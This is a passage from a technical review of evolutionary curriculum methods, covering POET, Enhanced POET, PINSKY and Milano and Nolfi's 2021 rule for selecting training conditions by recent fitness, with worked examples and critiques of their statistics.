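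Transfer helped in one case where an agent had learned to move forward on flat ground in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET created a child of the flat terrain with small stumps and placed a copy of the agent in it. The copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching agent on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer, it reached 309 and never stood up. Training on the harder terrain led to a better solution on the easier one, which would not have happened under a schedule that never returns to earlier terrain.

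POET also often transferred agents between terrains. In each run, it tested agents on terrains other than their own about 19,000 times and replaced the current agent about half the time. Some of these replacements were probably mistakes, since a newcomer needed only one better score and scores vary by luck.

### Enhanced POET

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) tightened the transfer rule. A newcomer now had to beat the highest of the current agent's last five scores both before and after one training step. The share of tests that led to a replacement fell from 50% to 22%, and POET solved equally hard and varied terrains with about 80% of the computation it had needed before. Part of the reduction came from skipping the training step for newcomers that failed the first test. Removing the training step for all newcomers worked poorly.

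The larger change was to the measure of novelty. The original version compared terrain settings, so it could be used only where somebody had chosen settings that describe the environment well. It could also count two terrains as different when they made the same demands on the agents. The new measure compares how terrains rank the agents, in four steps:

1. Score every current and past agent on the terrain.
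2. Set very low scores to a lower bound and very high scores to an upper bound, because differences among agents that fail badly or succeed easily say little about what can still be learned.
3. Replace the scores with ranks, spaced evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. Take the distance between two terrains as the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

For example, suppose that five agents finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on flat ground, from worst to best. Agent A walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy there but helps it over stumps. On a stumpy terrain A is the best and the other four keep their order. A's rank changes by 1 and each of the others changes by 0.25, so the distance is

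√(1² + 4 × 0.25²) ≈ 1.12.

A terrain that reversed the whole order would be about 1.58 from flat ground, and one that left the order unchanged would be at distance zero even if it looked nothing like flat ground.

The new measure applies de Jong and Pollack's idea that a test is valuable for the distinctions it makes between solvers. But POET uses it only to choose among terrains that have passed the minimal criterion, so a terrain cannot be admitted merely because it ranks the agents in an unusual order. On the original terrains, the new measure led to the same variety and difficulty as the old one, but took about 82% more computation. Its advantage is that it works without any description of the terrain.

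Wang and colleagues needed that for their third change, a richer way of describing terrain. A small neural network takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. The first networks produce flat or sloping ground, which becomes more intricate as NEAT adds neurons and connections. In principle such a network can produce any landscape, whereas the old settings allowed only stumps, gaps, steps and roughness.

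### Counting new environments

Such a run has no fixed target, so a rising score cannot measure progress. Wang and colleagues instead count the new environments that the system solves. An environment qualifies if it is neither too easy nor too hard when they test it against all the agents from the run so far, including those no longer in use, and if the system eventually solves it. A generator of impossible terrains would therefore score zero, as would one that produced only terrains an earlier agent could already handle.

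Wang and colleagues compared the two versions over 60,000 iterations, with five runs of each. The original POET's count rose at a similar rate at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's count was still rising at the end, though a little more slowly after 30,000. They attribute this slowdown to harder terrains, which need more training before they can reproduce.

"Enhanced POET" attributes the original version's plateau to its limited terrain settings, which eventually ran out of new combinations. Because the enhanced runs changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, the comparison cannot show what each change contributed. The results are still reasonable evidence that an admission rule can keep finding suitable challenges for a long time if the generator can make them. One run with 40 terrains at a time took a lot of computation, about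 12 days on 750 processor cores.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the tests against direct training and a hand-built path, this time with PPO as well as OpenAI-ES. From each of five POET runs they chose three terrains, taking the one with the lowest initial score from those solved early, midway and near the end. The new hand-built path started on flat ground and raised the height of the whole landscape towards the target by 2% at a time. They made five attempts at each of the 15 targets with each combination of algorithm and approach, for a total of 300 runs.

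Both approaches could solve early terrains but did significantly worse than POET on later ones. With either algorithm, direct training solved none of the terrains from near the end of a run. These results make it less likely that the 2019 findings depended on a peculiarity of OpenAI-ES or of the first hand-built path. The targets were again terrains that POET had solved, so its success rate was necessarily 100%.

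### Limits that depend on the task

The values 50 and 300 make sense only for this walker and this reward. Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022), in *Watts*, tried the same kind of rule on mazes, where an agent that reaches the goal at step M receives a reward of

1 − M/500.

The limits were 0.1 and 0.9. After 10,000 rounds, only about one in 800 attempts at reproduction had succeeded, and POET had rejected almost all the other mazes as too hard.

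The cause is the reward, which falls between 0.1 and 0.9 only when the agent finds the goal in 50 to 450 steps. An agent that comes close but never arrives earns nothing, so the rule in effect requires the parent maze's agent to solve the new maze immediately. This is even stricter than minimal criterion coevolution, where any agent in the population may solve the maze. POET could identify terrain that the walker could almost cross because the walker was rewarded for distance, but the maze reward gives no credit for partial progress.

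Suitable limits can fail on the original task too. When Dharna and colleagues trained a walker whose actions involved no randomness, it soon scored above the upper limit on flat ground but struggled to reach the lower limit on more complicated terrain. POET then stopped adding difficult terrains. The slightly altered terrains were probably too easy and the rest too hard, with almost nothing in between. Adding randomness to the walker's actions restored the expected behaviour.

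PINSKY, a version of POET for video games, uses two game-playing programs instead of reward limits to set the range of difficulty. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, studied it on a simplified Zelda game in which the agent carries a key to a door while monsters chase it. A level is too easy if a program that acts at random can win, and too hard if a planning program cannot. The planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries possible sequences of moves in a copy of the game before choosing a move.

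This criterion doesn't need to be tuned to the reward, but the planner needs a fast simulator. It is also less sensitive to relative difficulty than POET's criterion, because neither the random agent nor the planner improves during the run. A level can pass even if every evolving agent fails it completely or solves it easily.

Dharna and colleagues made two runs without the criterion. The levels became much more alike, and agents solved fewer of them. In the game with one door, agents solved 61%, compared with 90% and 83% in two runs with the criterion. In the version with several doors, they solved 10%, compared with 29%. The loss of variety is the clearer finding, because some levels in the runs without the criterion may have been impossible, which would lower the percentage solved even if the agents were just as good.

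Later work on regret-based environment design replaces raw reward with the gap between an agent's score and the best achievable one.

### Agents fitted to one terrain

Between transfers, a POET agent trains only on its own terrain and keeps its place by doing well there, so it isn't rewarded for coping with other terrains. To test the consequences, Wang and colleagues' 2020 work took the first 80 terrains that one run of Enhanced POET had created and solved, and scored each terrain's agent on all 80. Every agent solved its own terrain, but agents did poorly on terrains created much later than their own, as one would expect if difficulty rises during a run.

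The later agents also had limited success on earlier terrains. If they had added new skills to old ones, they should have passed most of these. Wang and colleagues conclude that the run produced specialists and no agent that could solve all or most of the terrains. The test covers a single run, and they present the scores as shades of grey without averages. The terrains also came from that same run, and some of the agents' ancestors had trained on them, so the test should be easier than one on held-out conditions.

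Specialisation is acceptable if the experimenter wants a collection of difficult terrains with a solution to each, but it is a problem if the aim is one controller that can walk anywhere. To avoid this problem, Milano and Nolfi's 2021 method scores every agent on a range of conditions, which are chosen from a fixed set according to recent fitness.

PINSKY produced specialists too, and no single agent solved all the levels. An agent that could would have spread to all 30 places in the population and ended transfers, which Dharna and colleagues never saw happen. They suspect that the network's design was partly to blame, because it received a map of the entire level, while the walker senses only its own body and the ground ahead. The Enhanced POET grid suggests that a local view is not enough to prevent specialisation.

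Dharna and colleagues mainly wanted to know where useful transfers come from. After each run, they sorted the levels into types by the numbers of doors, monsters, walls and keys and the lengths of the paths between them. Most transfers were between levels of the same type (66% in one run). Yet they report that in the six runs with the minimal criterion, between 39% and 75% of the solved levels had involved a transfer from another type. They conclude that transfers between types were rare but crucial.

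The figures support the first half of that claim better than the second. A solved level might have been solved without the transfer, and unsolved levels may have received just as many transfers. A caption also defines the same percentages differently, as the chance that a level was solved given a transfer from another type. The boundaries between types depend partly on the chosen standard of similarity. A stricter standard doubled the number of types, which would turn some transfers within a type into transfers between types. The original POET's runs without transfer are better evidence that transfer is necessary, although they do not show which transfers mattered.

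More frequent transfers did not produce better agents. Under the game's built-in reward, an agent earns one point for each monster it kills, one for picking up the key and one for opening the door. An agent that kills two monsters can therefore replace one that has found the key but killed nothing, even though it is no closer to winning. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded agents for winning quickly instead, transfers became less common and agents solved more levels. With one door, the share of levels solved rose from 62% to at least 83%.

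In one run with several doors, a mutation moved a monster into the direct path between the agent's starting point and the key. The agent assigned to the new level never solved it while the level was in the population, but it learned enough there to solve the parent level, which the parent's own agent had failed to solve.

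## 2021: choosing from a fixed set by recent fitness

Milano and Nolfi (2021) wanted one controller that could handle a range of conditions, rather than specialists like POET's. Their algorithm records how well recent agents performed in each condition of a fixed set, such as the walker's 3,125 courses, and uses these results to choose conditions for the next agents.

### Where the choice enters

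Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced OpenAI-ES, the main algorithm in these experiments. As Milano and Nolfi use it, each generation has four steps:

1. Make 20 pairs of altered copies of the parent, with opposite random changes in each pair.
2. Score each of the 40 agents in η episodes and average the results.
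3. Rank the averages and replace them with evenly spaced values from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.
4. Multiply each agent's random changes by its rank value, average the products, and move the parent's weights in the resulting direction.

The conditions matter only in step 2, where the standard algorithm draws η of them at random for each agent. The new method replaces that draw, so it can work with any evolutionary algorithm that scores agents over several episodes.

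### From scores to groups

For the first tenth of the run, the algorithm still chooses conditions at random, because it has no scores to go by. After that it chooses them as follows:

1. For each condition, average the last five scores, whichever agents earned them. Call this average ρ.
2. Rescale the averages so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: ρ̂ = (ρ − min) / (max − min).
3. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into η intervals, one for each episode. Conditions in the same interval form a group.
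4. For each agent, draw one condition at random from each group. If a group is empty, draw from one of the two nearest groups that are not, chosen at random.

A difficulty function, f, sets the boundaries between groups. Group e contains the conditions whose rescaled average lies between f((e − 1)/η) and f(e/η). Milano and Nolfi tried the linear function f(x) = x and the powers x², x³ and x⁴.

The table shows the method applied to seven invented courses. Each agent gets four episodes, and the quadratic function gives boundaries of 0, 1/16, 1/4, 9/16 and 1.

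| Course | Average of last five scores | Rescaled average | Group | Chance that an agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 1 (hardest) | 1/2 |
| B | 32 | 0.05 | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | 56 | 0.15 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 116 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 188 | 0.70 | 4 (easiest) | 1/3 |
| F | 224 | 0.85 | 4 | 1/3 |
| G | 260 | 1 | 4 | 1/3 |

If the agents then learn to handle course A and its average rises to 140, B has the lowest average, so the scale starts at 32. A moves to 0.47 and joins D in the third group. B is now alone in the hardest group, so every agent has to attempt it, even though its average has not changed.

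POET requires the experimenter to set limits that suit the reward, and rescaling removes that need. But rescaling also magnifies small differences between courses. If the averages for all the courses lie between 290 and 300 points, a course averaging 290 still counts as the hardest, even though the agents nearly always finish it and the gap may be mostly luck.

From the end of the random phase to the end of the run, the method gives each agent the same spread of conditions over the rescaled range, so it does not progress from easy to hard as a schedule does. The agents' progress changes only which conditions belong to which group.

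### The difficulty function

With four episodes and the quadratic function, the hardest group covers 1/16 of the range and the easiest covers 7/16. If 1,000 conditions are spread evenly over the range, the hardest group holds 62.5 of them on average and the easiest holds 437.5. Each agent gets one condition from each group, so a given condition in the hardest group comes up seven times as often as one in the easiest. Compared with random selection, the hard condition comes up four times as often and the easy one a little over half as often.

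A higher exponent strengthens this preference, and so does a larger number of episodes. The table again assumes an even spread of conditions.

| Difficulty function | Draws of a hardest-group condition per draw of an easiest-group one, η = 4 | The same, η = 10 | Average rescaled score of the conditions drawn, η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| x² | 7 | 19 | 0.34 |
| x³ | 37 | 271 | 0.25 |
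| x⁴ | 175 | 3,439 | 0.20 |

With the fourth power and ten episodes, the hardest group covers only a ten-thousandth of the range. If 3,125 courses were evenly spread, that group would usually contain only the course with the lowest average, which always rescales to 0. All 40 agents would attempt that course in each generation. If its average was low only by chance, the new scores would soon correct it.

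Milano and Nolfi say that the linear function leaves the overall difficulty the same as under random selection, but this is true only if the conditions are spread evenly over the range. Suppose 70% of them are in the lowest quarter, as might happen early in a run when the agents fail most courses. An agent with four episodes would get an average of 2.8 of these hard conditions under random selection, but only one under the linear function. So the linear function can make the tests easier, as well as giving every agent the same mix.

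### Harder than the middle

Under the logistic model, the most informative pass rate is one half, but the power functions set targets well below that. With the cubic function, for example, half the groups lie below a rescaled score of 0.125.

If the rescaled score is the pass rate, p, and there are many groups with conditions spread evenly over the range, the average p(1−p) of the conditions drawn is about 0.17 with the linear function and 0.11 with the cubic one. By this measure, preferring hard conditions makes the average episode about a third less informative. The loss is only about a sixth if each course consists of five logistic obstacles in a row, because the best pass rate for such a course is lower.

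There may still be good reason to prefer hard conditions. The quantity p(1−p) measures how well an episode separates two agents that differ in general skill, but the agents may also need to learn something specific, such as how to cross a hole. Milano and Nolfi want the conditions to challenge the agents' current weaknesses, where the agents also have the most to gain. An agent that already averages 0.95 out of 1 on a course can gain at most 0.05 there. Because the walker's scores are graded, even a course that every agent fails can help tell the agents apart.

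### Impossible conditions

The method never excludes a condition. Milano and Nolfi consider this an advantage, because occasional tests keep the difficulty estimates up to date and reduce the risk that agents adapt to only a few conditions. But the method also keeps impossible conditions. If every agent gets the minimum score in a condition, that condition's rescaled average is always 0, so it stays in the hardest group for the whole run.

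With ten episodes, the cubic function gives boundaries of 0, 0.001, 0.008, 0.027, 0.064, 0.125, 0.216, 0.343, 0.512, 0.729 and 1. If 10% of the conditions are impossible and the rest score above 0.3, with some in each of the four highest groups, then groups 2 to 6 are empty. Each empty group borrows a condition from group 1 or group 7 with equal chance.

| Group | Range of rescaled scores | Conditions in the group | Average episodes per agent |
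|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.001 | All the impossible ones | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| 2–6 | 0.001 to 0.216 | None | – |
| 7 | 0.216 to 0.343 | Those just above 0.3 | 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 |
| 8–10 | 0.343 to 1 | All the others | 3 |

On average, 3.5 of an agent's ten episodes use impossible conditions, compared with one under random selection. This assumes that "the two nearest" groups are the nearest one on each side. If both can be on the same side, groups 5 and 6 borrow from groups 7 and 8 instead, and the average falls to 2.5.

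The 3.5 figure does not depend on how many conditions are impossible. A single impossible course among 3,125 would take up just as many episodes, whereas an agent would have only about a 1 in 300 chance of meeting it under random selection. By the same reasoning, the method does better than random selection if more than 35% of the conditions are impossible.

The problem comes from the gap between scores in the impossible conditions and scores in the rest. If every group contained possible conditions, the impossible ones would take at most one episode in ten. But the gap tends to widen during a run, since the agents' scores rise in the possible conditions and stay at the minimum in the others. Without the impossible conditions, a condition at 0.3 would rescale to 0, and the hardest of the possible conditions would fill the lower groups. The cubic function worsens the problem by putting so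 many group boundaries near zero. With the linear function, only two groups would be empty and the impossible conditions would take two episodes.

Borrowing also weakens the guarantee that every agent faces the same mix of difficulty. If the algorithm chooses randomly for each agent separately, one agent may get one impossible condition and another six. The second agent would score about 0.16 lower on the rescaled range, even if they were identical.

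The study's other task, balancing two poles on a moving cart, shows how a set might include impossible conditions by accident. In the most extreme starting positions, the cart is less than half a metre from the end of the track and moving towards it at about 1.2 metres per second. If the agent does nothing, the cart leaves the track in under 0.4 seconds, but braking tips the poles forward. Some of these positions may be impossible for any controller. Even those could still be useful for selection, because the agent earns a point for every time step before it fails, and some agents may last longer than others.

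Recent scores alone can't separate an impossible condition from one the agents will master 500 generations later. The same problem arises with language models. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes success rate or accuracy as a common signal for adjusting the difficulty of their tasks. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026), which makes such tasks harder over successive generations, limits its comparison to 15 generations because a pass rate of zero cannot show whether later changes have any effect. Discarding every condition with a long record of failure would remove the impossible ones, but also conditions that might have become useful later.

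### Settings the method adds

A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter chooses before a run. Milano and Nolfi's method adds at least four, although they say it adds none. The four are the exponent of the difficulty function, the number of scores to average, the length of the random phase, and the grid of conditions. The method also uses the number of episodes, which the standard algorithm already had, to set the number of groups.

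Milano and Nolfi describe the exponent as a way to vary the preference for hard conditions, and nothing in the method determines its value.

Averaging five scores works better for graded results than for passes and fails. An average of five pass-or-fail results can take only six values, so with ten groups at least four are always empty. The average is also unreliable, because a course that agents pass 20% of the time has about a one in three chance of five failures in a row. A longer record would be more precise but would include results from older agents.

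How old a condition's scores are also depends on its group. In the example with 1,000 conditions, 40 agents would replace all five scores in about eight generations for a condition in the hardest group, and in about 55 for one in the easiest. Agents therefore quickly retest a course that looks hard because of bad luck, but take longer to retest one that looks easy because of good luck or that they have since forgotten how to cross. Gathercole's age term guaranteed that an unused case would eventually return, whereas here that depends on a random draw within the group.

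The random phase has to be long enough to collect these scores. The conditions in pole balancing vary in six ways: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of each pole. With five values for each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 conditions. Milano and Nolfi gave each run a billion time steps, so a random phase lasting a tenth of the run has 100 million. Since no episode lasts more than 1,000 steps, this allows at least 100,000 episodes, or an average of about six per condition. There would be more in practice, because early agents drop the poles quickly. A tenth of the run is enough for this grid, but might not be for a much larger one.

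The cart's position and the other starting values are continuous, but the algorithm needs repeated scores for the same condition. The experimenter therefore has to choose a fixed grid of values instead of drawing new ones each time. A coarser grid builds up scores faster but leaves larger gaps between conditions.

With 40 agents and ten episodes each, random selection would pick a given walking course about every eight generations and a given cart starting position about every 39. The last five scores for a starting position would span nearly 200 generations. Adding another variable with five values would make that span five times as long.

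To deal with this growth, Milano and Nolfi suggest training a neural network on the stored scores to predict the difficulty of any condition, including ones no agent has tried. They left this to future work, and the network would add more settings to choose.

The claim is more convincing as a statement about tuning. The same window of five scores and the same random phase worked on two quite different tasks, so these settings may not need much adjustment. But Milano and Nolfi report results for only one value of each, so it is unclear how much the settings matter.

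### Why they did not generate conditions

Milano and Nolfi chose a fixed set mainly to avoid overfitting, in which agents do well in the conditions they evolved in and badly elsewhere. They accept that a program can generate useful conditions when only a few variables define them, such as the position of a goal an agent must reach. They doubt that a generator would produce enough variety when there are many variables. They also object that competitive coevolution works only for tasks that can take the form of a contest, and that it does not reliably lead to harder problems.

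A fixed set protects variety in one way, because every condition remains available however the agents develop. It also defines the goal, which for Milano and Nolfi is high average fitness over all the courses. A generator could drift towards courses that have little to do with that average. Milano and Nolfi did not compare their method with a generator, so their experiments do not test this argument. Enhanced POET's terrains were varied but its agents were specialists, so varied conditions alone do not produce a general controller.

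Agents evolved on the pole-balancing grid could overfit to the five chosen values of each variable and do worse on values between them. Testing the agents from random starting positions within the full ranges, as Milano and Nolfi did, can reveal this.

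## What the 2021 experiments show

Milano and Nolfi compared five versions of OpenAI-ES. One drew evaluation conditions at random, and the other four used the selection method with a linear, quadratic, cubic or quartic difficulty function. They ran each version ten times on each of two tasks.

The first task was to balance two poles, one metre and half a metre long, on a cart. The agent sensed the cart's position and the poles' angles but not their speeds, so its network had a memory. An episode ended early if a pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart left its 4.8-metre track. After each run of a billion time steps, Milano and Nolfi tested the best agent in 1,000 episodes with random starting states.

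The second task was the hardcore walker, with 300 million steps per run and a final test of 500 episodes on random courses. The paper gives the number of possible courses as 3,625 instead of 3,125.

### Which differences were significant

On both tasks, all three power functions (quadratic, cubic and quartic) beat random selection and the linear function. The cubic function also beat the other two on pole balancing, but the three did not differ significantly on the walker. The table gives the p-values for all ten pairs, taken from the paper's preprint.

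| Versions compared | Pole balancing | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Random and linear | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Random and quadratic | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Random and cubic | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| Random and quartic | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| Linear and quadratic | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Linear and cubic | 0.0008 | 0.006 |
| Linear and quartic | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Quadratic and cubic | 0.005 | 0.06 |
| Quadratic and quartic | 0.08 | 0.08 |
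| Cubic and quartic | 0.006 | 0.1 |

The paper's main text reports p < 0.001 for all six comparisons of a power function with random selection or the linear function on pole balancing, but three of these p-values are larger than 0.001.

Making ten comparisons also raises the chance that one of them looks significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of comparisons. Milano and Nolfi give a factor of five, although five versions make ten pairs, and they don't make clear whether the printed values already include it. If they do, changing the factor to ten doubles the values but changes none of the conclusions. If they don't, the usual 5% standard requires a printed value below 0.005. The cubic and quartic functions would still significantly outperform random selection on both tasks, but the linear function would no longer do so on either.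 The evidence for preferring hard conditions is therefore stronger than the evidence for the linear function.

For the walker, the paper also reports p > 0.05 for an overall test of the five versions, while stating that at least one version did better than others. This is almost certainly a misprint for p < 0.05. The pairwise results imply that the random version ranked well below the rest and the linear version well below the powers, which would give an overall p-value under 0.01.

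Milano and Nolfi show the sizes of the differences only in box plots, with no medians or averages printed. The p-values indicate how consistently one version beat another. They come from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares each of the ten runs of one version with each of the ten runs of the other, making 100 pairs. The cubic version must have won more than 90 of the pairs against random selection on pole balancing to get a p-value of 0.0002. The linear version must have won between about 80 and 95 on each task, depending on how they calculated and corrected the p-values. A version can win nearly every pair by a small margin, so these counts do not show how much better the agents were.

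The powers tied on the walker, but this is weak evidence that the exponent doesn't matter there, because ten runs per version can be too few to detect a moderate difference, and the three p-values are between 0.06 and 0.1. The cubic function is a reasonable first choice, but it is clearly better on only one task.

Milano and Nolfi repeated the experiment with the simpler algorithm that replaces the worse half of the population each generation. The cubic function beat random selection on both tasks (p < 0.001 for each), so the benefit does not depend on how OpenAI-ES uses the scores. They did not test the linear function with this algorithm, so the repeated experiment doesn't help explain where the benefit comes from.

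### Why the linear function helped

Milano and Nolfi attribute the linear function's gain to fairer tests, because giving every agent a similar mix of conditions makes scores depend less on which conditions an agent happens to get. But the linear function also changes the average difficulty unless the conditions are spread evenly over the range of scores.

Suppose that late in a run the agents do well in most conditions, with 80% of the rescaled scores spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 and the other 20% spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. Each agent gets ten episodes. The last column of the table shows an alternative that Milano and Nolfi did not test, in which all ten groups contain the same number of conditions.

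| | Random | Linear function | Equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the hardest fifth of conditions | 2 on average | 8 | 2 |
| Average rescaled score of the conditions drawn | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation of that average between agents | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In this example, the linear function reduces the role of luck in which episodes each agent gets, as Milano and Nolfi claim. But it also gives each agent four times as many hard episodes, and they attribute a preference for hard episodes only to the power functions. Early in a run, the linear function tends to make the tests easier instead. Its gain could come from fairer tests, from a change in difficulty, or from both.

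Equal-sized groups would separate the two effects. The algorithm would rank all the conditions by recent score, divide the list into as many equal groups as there are episodes, and draw one condition from each group. Every condition would be as likely to be drawn as under random selection, so the average difficulty would stay the same. Any gain over random selection would then come from giving the agents the same mix of easy and hard conditions, and any remaining gap from the linear version would come from the change in difficulty.

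The cubic function needs a similar control. For each episode, the algorithm could pick one of the cubic groups at random instead of taking one condition from every group. This would keep the preference for hard conditions, but agents would no longer face the same mix.

How the random version chose its starting states in pole balancing could also have affected the comparison. The paper says in one place that evolution used five fixed values of each variable, and in another that the standard algorithm drew from the full continuous ranges. If the random version used continuous values and the others used the fixed values, that may explain part of the difference. For example, if the five values include both ends of the range, 40% of random draws from them put a given variable at an extreme.

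Milano and Nolfi limited time steps rather than generations, so a run with shorter episodes can include more generations. A pole-balancing episode ends when the agent fails, so hard conditions tend to use fewer steps. If episodes average 400 steps instead of 800, a billion steps allow twice as many generations. That would be a real gain in efficiency, but it would come from shorter episodes rather than a better selection signal. The effect on the walker is harder to predict, since a robot may fall early or stand in front of an obstacle until time runs out.

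### Whether less luck produces better agents

Even if the linear function mainly reduced luck, it would not necessarily produce better agents. In *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) evolved five kinds of simulated robot with OpenAI-ES. They use "morphological variation" to mean changes in a robot's starting posture and noise in its motors, not changes in the shape of its body.

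They measured luck by testing each population twice and comparing the two rankings. The measure is the average change in an agent's rank divided by the largest possible change. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and about one third if they are unrelated. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

(0.333 − measure) / 0.333.

With the larger variation in starting posture, the ratio was 25% for a one-legged hopper and 3% for a humanoid. In a population of 40, a ratio of 25% means that a hopper moved about ten places from one test to the next. Effective movement still evolved in every robot except the humanoid, which learned to walk in most runs once Carvalho and Nolfi reduced the variation in its starting posture.

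Carvalho and Nolfi then gave each agent 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 episodes, and increased the total budget in proportion so that extra episodes did not reduce the number of generations. More episodes significantly improved results for the hopper, the humanoid and the ant, a four-legged robot, but made no significant difference for the half-cheetah and significantly worsened results for a two-legged walker on flat ground. They suggest that averaging over many episodes can favour mediocre but reliable behaviour, and that occasionally selecting a weaker agent helps a population escape a dead end.

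These results make Milano and Nolfi's explanation less certain but don't refute it, because adding episodes is not the same as equalising their difficulty, and posture on flat ground varies the conditions much less than 3,125 obstacle courses do. The ranking measure could test part of the explanation directly. The same 40 agents could go through two rounds of tests with random conditions and two with the linear function. Comparing how much their ranks changed between rounds under each method would show how much the function reduces the effect of luck.

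Carvalho and Nolfi also expected that increasing the motor noise gradually, either within each episode or over the generations, would help. It did no better than constant noise.

### Comparisons that are missing

The most useful comparison missing from the 2021 experiments is with shared conditions, which also give every agent a test of the same difficulty but require no record of past scores. Nolfi's group had already used shared conditions for pole balancing in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi, 2017). They gave all agents in a generation the same random set of conditions, varying the slope and friction of the track as well as the starting state.

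With the best settings for each, the average score on new random conditions was 659 out of 1,000 when the set never changed and 710 when it changed every generation. Changing it every 100 generations did significantly better than either, whether Milano and colleagues matched the number of evaluations or the number of generations. Intervals from 10 to 200 generations worked about equally well. Keeping a set for longer seems to give useful mutations time to spread, as Pagliuca and Nolfi's results with CMA-ES also suggest.

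Milano and colleagues also checked whether some sets of conditions were especially good for evolution. They took populations from different stages of a run and evolved copies of each for 500 generations on 100 different sets of 50 random conditions. In the early stages, the agents improved by similar amounts on all the sets. Random sets of 50 probably contain much the same mix of difficulties, so this result is consistent with the 2021 finding that hard conditions help. It also suggests that shared random sets would have been a strong competitor to the selection method.

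In the 2021 experiments, Milano and Nolfi did not compare their method with POET on the same courses, or with selecting conditions by learning progress, which they mention as an alternative to difficulty. They write in their abstract that the method outperforms "conventional learning methods", but they compared it only with the same two evolutionary algorithms using random conditions, not with reinforcement learning.

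The final tests also stayed within the range of the training conditions. The pole-balancing test included settings between the five grid values, but the walker's test reused the 3,125 courses from evolution. That second test shows how well the agents handled those courses, which was the stated goal, but not whether they could cross a taller stump or a longer course.

Milano and Nolfi also compared the cubic function with random selection on each of 729 starting states and on each walking course. The cubic version did at least as well in the large majority of both, which is good evidence that its higher average did not come from gains in a few hard conditions at the expense of many others.

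### How the number of conditions limits the method

In pole balancing, episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so a billion steps allow at least a million episodes, an average of at least 64 for each of the 15,625 starting states. Adding one more variable with five values would increase the number of states to 78,125 and reduce that average to about 13. Adding two such variables would reduce it to fewer than three, too few to fill the record of five scores that the method uses.

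Easy conditions get far fewer episodes than these averages, and hard ones get more. With ten episodes per agent and conditions spread evenly over the range, the cubic function's easiest group contains about 27% of the conditions but receives a tenth of the episodes. A condition that stayed in that group throughout would get about 28 episodes in the original task, including those from the random phase. With one more variable, it would get five or six. Its last five scores would then cover nearly the whole run, so it could become hard again without being noticed.

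Real runs allow more episodes than this because many episodes end early. But each new variable still divides the number of episodes per state by five, so a larger budget makes room for only a few more variables.

Milano and Nolfi propose using a neural network to estimate difficulty. In pole balancing, the network would take the six starting values as inputs and predict the agents' score. If agents often fail when the cart starts near the end of the track and moves outwards, the network could predict a low score for similar states that no agent has tried. It also would not need a fixed grid.

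For the walker, the saving could be large. If the score were roughly a base value plus a separate effect for the type of obstacle at each position, all 3,125 courses could be described by 21 numbers, consisting of the base value and four differences for each of the five positions. The real pattern is probably less simple because landing badly after one obstacle may make the next one harder. The network's predictions would also have to change as the agents improve. Old scores would reflect what used to be difficult, but using only recent scores would leave less training data. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions would need to be.

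### Follow-ups

No independent replication of the 2021 results seems to have appeared by 2026. Nolfi's publication list on dblp, which runs to 2025, contains no title that suggests a replication or a direct extension of the method. Choosing conditions by recent fitness has not replaced simpler schedules either. In 2026, for example, Cicala and colleagues moved their whole population through a fixed list of tasks.

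In the closest later work on robot bodies, *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) vary the bodies themselves. They cite Milano and Nolfi but aim for variety without increasing difficulty. They evolved controllers for four simulated tasks on up to 64 versions of a robot, for example by changing the length and width of its legs. All agents in a generation controlled the same body, and the next generation got the next body on a list. The algorithm also tested each generation's best agent on every body and kept the agent with the best average score.

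On the walker, this method reached its reported results after about 170,000 evaluations, or 1,950 generations. A comparison method that tested every agent on all 64 bodies used about 290,000 evaluations in only 200 generations and produced significantly worse controllers. Triebold and Yaman's results are further evidence that testing all agents under the same condition, and changing it over time, can be a good use of a limited budget.

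The order of the bodies also mattered on the walker and a cart with one pole. Going through the bodies systematically in small steps worked better than a random order, and a random walk with large jumps worked worst. Triebold and Yaman attribute the advantage of the systematic order to the small differences between successive bodies. This result supports gradual change, but it does not test the 2021 method, because the list did not rank the bodies by difficulty and restarted after the last one.

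The experiments also tested controllers on bodies outside the training list, including some far outside its range. For the cart, controllers evolved on one body coped with 37% of a wide range of bodies, compared with 69% for those evolved on 64. The walker's results are harder to interpret as evidence for a single general controller, because when progress stalled, the algorithm set aside the bodies that the current controller handled badly and evolved another controller for them. With 64 bodies, it needed an average of 2.5 controllers.

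## 2021 to 2026: regret, learnability and learning progress

Most of the recent work on choosing conditions trains agents by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each connection weight would affect performance and then adjusts all the weights together. These studies usually train a single agent with PPO. Only the environments evolve, if anything does, so the results may not carry over to evolving agents. Milano and Nolfi concluded in 2022 that PPO can tolerate more variation between conditions than OpenAI-ES, so a mix of conditions that suits a PPO agent could make an evolving population's scores depend mostly on luck.

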